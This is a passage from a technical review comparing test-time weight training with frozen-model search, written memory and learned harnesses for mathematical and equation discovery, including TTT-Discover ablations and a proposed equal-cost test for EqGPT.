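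Feedback did help on one harder task, writing a program that packs items of different sizes, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. Programs from independent sampling used 3.91 per cent too many bins on average, compared with 3.36 per cent when the search kept a population of good programs and recombined them. The second method did better in seven of nine comparisons and worse in none. A regression can't add up pieces of a program the way it adds up terms of an equation, so building on a good program is more valuable.

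### Training on one problem with TTT-Discover

The strongest case for updating the weights also comes from work on programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it. The system, TTT-Discover, uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, it picks eight earlier solutions, has the model write 64 new versions of each, scores all 512 attempts and makes one update to a small set of added weights. A run costs about $500.

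The training objective favours the best attempts over the average one. For the attempts that start from one earlier solution, it is

J = log (average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward. In the update, each attempt has the weight

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

and a separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Here β multiplies the reward, so a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly.

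Suppose 63 of the 64 attempts earn a reward of 0.5 and one earns 0.6. With a β of 2, the best attempt has a weight of +0.22. With a β of 50, its weight is +44 and each other attempt's is −0.7. A constant β is hard to choose because improvements shrink as the search goes on, so a value that works early later becomes too weak. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting solution by limiting how far the reweighted attempts may differ from the model's current output.

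The system also has to decide which earlier solutions to build on. It ranks each one by the best result that has come from it so far, plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the search has used it.

One test was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the goal is to find a function that proves a low upper bound on a certain constant. TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876, from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, but the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model also beat AlphaEvolve, with 0.380906. TTT-Discover's lead over sampling was much wider in a contest to write fast code for graphics processors. Its program ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 samples.

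Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately on the same contest, again with 25,600 attempts per version. They measured runtimes with their own timing program, so their figures differ slightly from the official ones.

| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β | yes | 1,203 |
| Constant β of 2 | yes | 1,484 |
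| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Adaptive β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions, without changing the weights, brought the largest gain, cutting the run time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds. Training cut the remaining time by 42 per cent, but by only 4 per cent when it used the ordinary average reward, which fits the earlier evidence that the average is the wrong target for a search. Each figure is for the best program from one run on one task, so the small differences mean little.

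Training achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch. This is a concern for EqGPT, whose network also writes every equation from scratch because it has no prompt in which to show earlier ones. But a short equation is much easier to write in one go than a fast program, so EqGPT may not share the weakness. Adding and removing terms in the elite equations would guard against it with little extra compute.

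Two related systems also combine a store of programs with reinforcement learning. At each of 65 steps, ThetaEvolve picks 32 programs from its archive, asks for 16 new versions of each, and trains on the results. EvoTune combines evolutionary search with weight updates, using a more standard training rule than TTT-Discover's. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with ThetaEvolve using similar 8-billion-parameter models. TTT-Discover proved tighter bounds on two problems about autocorrelation (how much a function overlaps with a shifted, mirrored copy of itself). On the first, where lower is better, its bound was 1.50525 against ThetaEvolve's 1.50681. On the second, where higher is better, it was 0.9472 against 0.9469, a gap too small to be strong evidence that TTT-Discover is better.

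### Written memory in place of training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced the training in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with a written memory for the frozen model and left the rest of each system unchanged.

The memory has two parts, and the model writes both. One holds up to 24 practical guidelines, for example that a certain function does not accept a certain argument. A guideline expires after 20 steps unless a new attempt confirms it. The other part holds strategies. Whenever a new program beats the one it started from, the model compares the two and writes down the idea behind the improvement. One such strategy is to average the gradients when several positions share the maximum. Half of all new attempts then receive an instruction that adapts a stored strategy to the program they start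 from.

The table compares training and memory with a version that has neither. The determinant problem is to find a 29 × 29 grid of 1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

| Problem (better direction) | System and model | Neither | Training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower) | TTT-Discover, 8B | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | TTT-Discover, 8B | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
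| Second autocorrelation (higher) | TTT-Discover, 8B | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | TTT-Discover, 120B | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | TTT-Discover, 120B | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | TTT-Discover, 120B | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8B | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
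| Third autocorrelation (lower) | ThetaEvolve, 8B | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| Determinant (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8B | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Memory gave the best result in every row. On the three problems where Liu and colleagues measured computation and time, with the 8-billion-parameter model in TTT-Discover, memory also took about a sixth of the computation and half the time, including the calls that wrote the notes.

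One weakness of this comparison is that Liu and colleagues ran the versions with memory and with neither memory nor training, but took the training results from the original papers. Small differences in software, or luck, could explain a gap as small as the one between 0.380932 and 0.380927. In two rows, the version with neither matched or beat the trained one, so some of the published gains from training may also be luck. The trained version did better in the other seven rows, including all three with the larger model.

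Using training and memory together did worse than memory alone on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it. On the second autocorrelation problem, it also did slightly worse than using neither. There is only one result for each combination, so these differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to use both.

These are mathematical constructions, and the advantage of memory may not carry over to fitting equations to data. A written memory also requires a model that can process natural language. EqGPT's network has a vocabulary of only 56 tokens, so it has to learn through its weights. Training it takes a few seconds per round, so skipping the updates would save far less time than it does with a large language model.

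### Training that carries over

When a search ends, what the model learned by updating its weights is usually lost. Two recent systems train in ways that keep what the model learned useful afterward.

The first, *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), keeps the solver frozen and trains a second model, the proposer, to write the solver's harness. A harness is everything around a model that shapes its work, such as its instructions, tools and search settings. The proposer's reward depends on the best solution the solver finds with each harness.

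Ma and colleagues compared three ways of using the same rewards: training the solver, training the proposer, or giving the proposer written feedback without training it. After 128 attempts, training the proposer reached normalised scores of 1.00 on minimum overlap and 0.90 on the second autocorrelation problem. Written feedback reached 0.34 and 0.41, and training the solver scored lower still on both.

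This is weak evidence against training the solver. Each result comes from a single run, and the solver trained on only 16 attempts per round, while TTT-Discover uses 512. Matching the number of attempts also doesn't match the amount of computation, because writing a harness and solving a problem require different amounts.

A harness has the advantage that other models can use it. Ma and colleagues gave harnesses learned with a 9-billion-parameter solver to five other models. Although there was only one search per model, the average score over eleven tasks rose for all five, by between 1.2 and 13.4 points.

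The second system works on equations, and its training carries over to new problems. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first improves the tools and then the model that uses them. GPT-5.5 starts with 25 general numerical tools and tries to solve a series of problems. After a failure, a second copy of GPT-5.5 decides whether a tool was missing or the model misused the ones it had, then writes a new tool or revises the instructions. The program accepts a change only if every problem solved so far remains solved. The final library has 33 tools.

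Li and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to use the library. They trained it on steps that GPT-5.5 took on invented equations, keeping only the steps that helped, for instance by reducing the error. They removed any training equation that matched one in the benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the synthetic part of LLM-SRBench and on a separate set of 240 Feynman problems, half of which include irrelevant variables.

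| Version | LLM-SRBench, synthetic | Feynman, all | Feynman, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools, no model | 43.4 | 33.3 | 23.0 |
| Improved tools, no model | 77.5 | 62.1 | 45.0 |
| Improved tools, untrained model | 66.7 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Improved tools, trained model | 79.1 | 63.8 | 51.0 |

In the versions without a model, a program ran every tool once in a fixed order and chose the best equation. This routine beat the untrained model in every column. Training made the model clearly better at using the tools, but the trained model beat the fixed routine by only about two problems on LLM-SRBench and four on the full Feynman set. Its six-point lead on the hard Feynman problems is more convincing, especially since the tools were developed without using those problems.

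So training on successful steps can carry over to new equations, although better tools produced most of the improvement. This training differs considerably from EqGPT's loop because it happened before the search, and the small model learned from a stronger model's successes rather than its own. Li and colleagues also tried adding large-scale reinforcement learning, which did not improve the results.

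### An equal-cost test

Running the search with and without retraining would show what the weight updates add to EqGPT, and the same test works for any other system. If the retrained version has earlier candidates in its prompt, the version with fixed weights needs them too. Otherwise, gains from building on those candidates will look like gains from training.

The two versions should use the same total time on the same machine, or the same amount of money, including any extra calls to write notes. Suppose a round of EqGPT takes 20 seconds, including five for fine-tuning. The frozen version then has time for about 2,670 candidates instead of 2,000.

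This shows how much the updates need to achieve. Suppose the frozen model writes the correct equation with a small probability p, and each update multiplies that probability by r. Over five rounds of 400 candidates, the expected number of correct equations is

400p (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)

compared with 2,670p for the frozen version. The two are equal when r is about 1.14, so each update has to raise the chance of writing the correct equation by 14 per cent to pay for itself. If training made the search six times as expensive, as it roughly did for the 8-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' study, each update would have to nearly double that chance.

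Test equations should be neither too easy nor too hard. If the starting model finds an equation in the first round, as EqGPT did on the disk, updating the weights cannot improve the result. The most informative equations are those that the model with frozen weights finds in about half its runs. The researcher should remove the test equations from the training text, as Xu and colleagues did, and count exact recoveries instead of comparing scores. The frozen and updated versions should get the same amount of tuning, on equations outside the test set, because the best share of random tokens may differ between them.

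Each version needs more than a handful of runs with different random seeds. If one version succeeds in four of five runs and the other in two of five, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With 18 successes in 20 against 12 in 20, it would do so about one time in 15. Twenty runs of five rounds take at most 50 minutes at EqGPT's speed. Recording how many seconds each run took to find the equation gives more information than counting successes.

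A third version, based on Li's audit, is worth adding. It collects every term that the starting model writes in a large batch, then searches for the small set of terms that scores best. If it finds the equation as often as the loop does, the model's main contribution is its list of terms, and a regression can do the rest. A fourth version could fine-tune on ten random candidates per round instead of the ten best. If it does as well as the loop, the gains do not come from learning what scored well.
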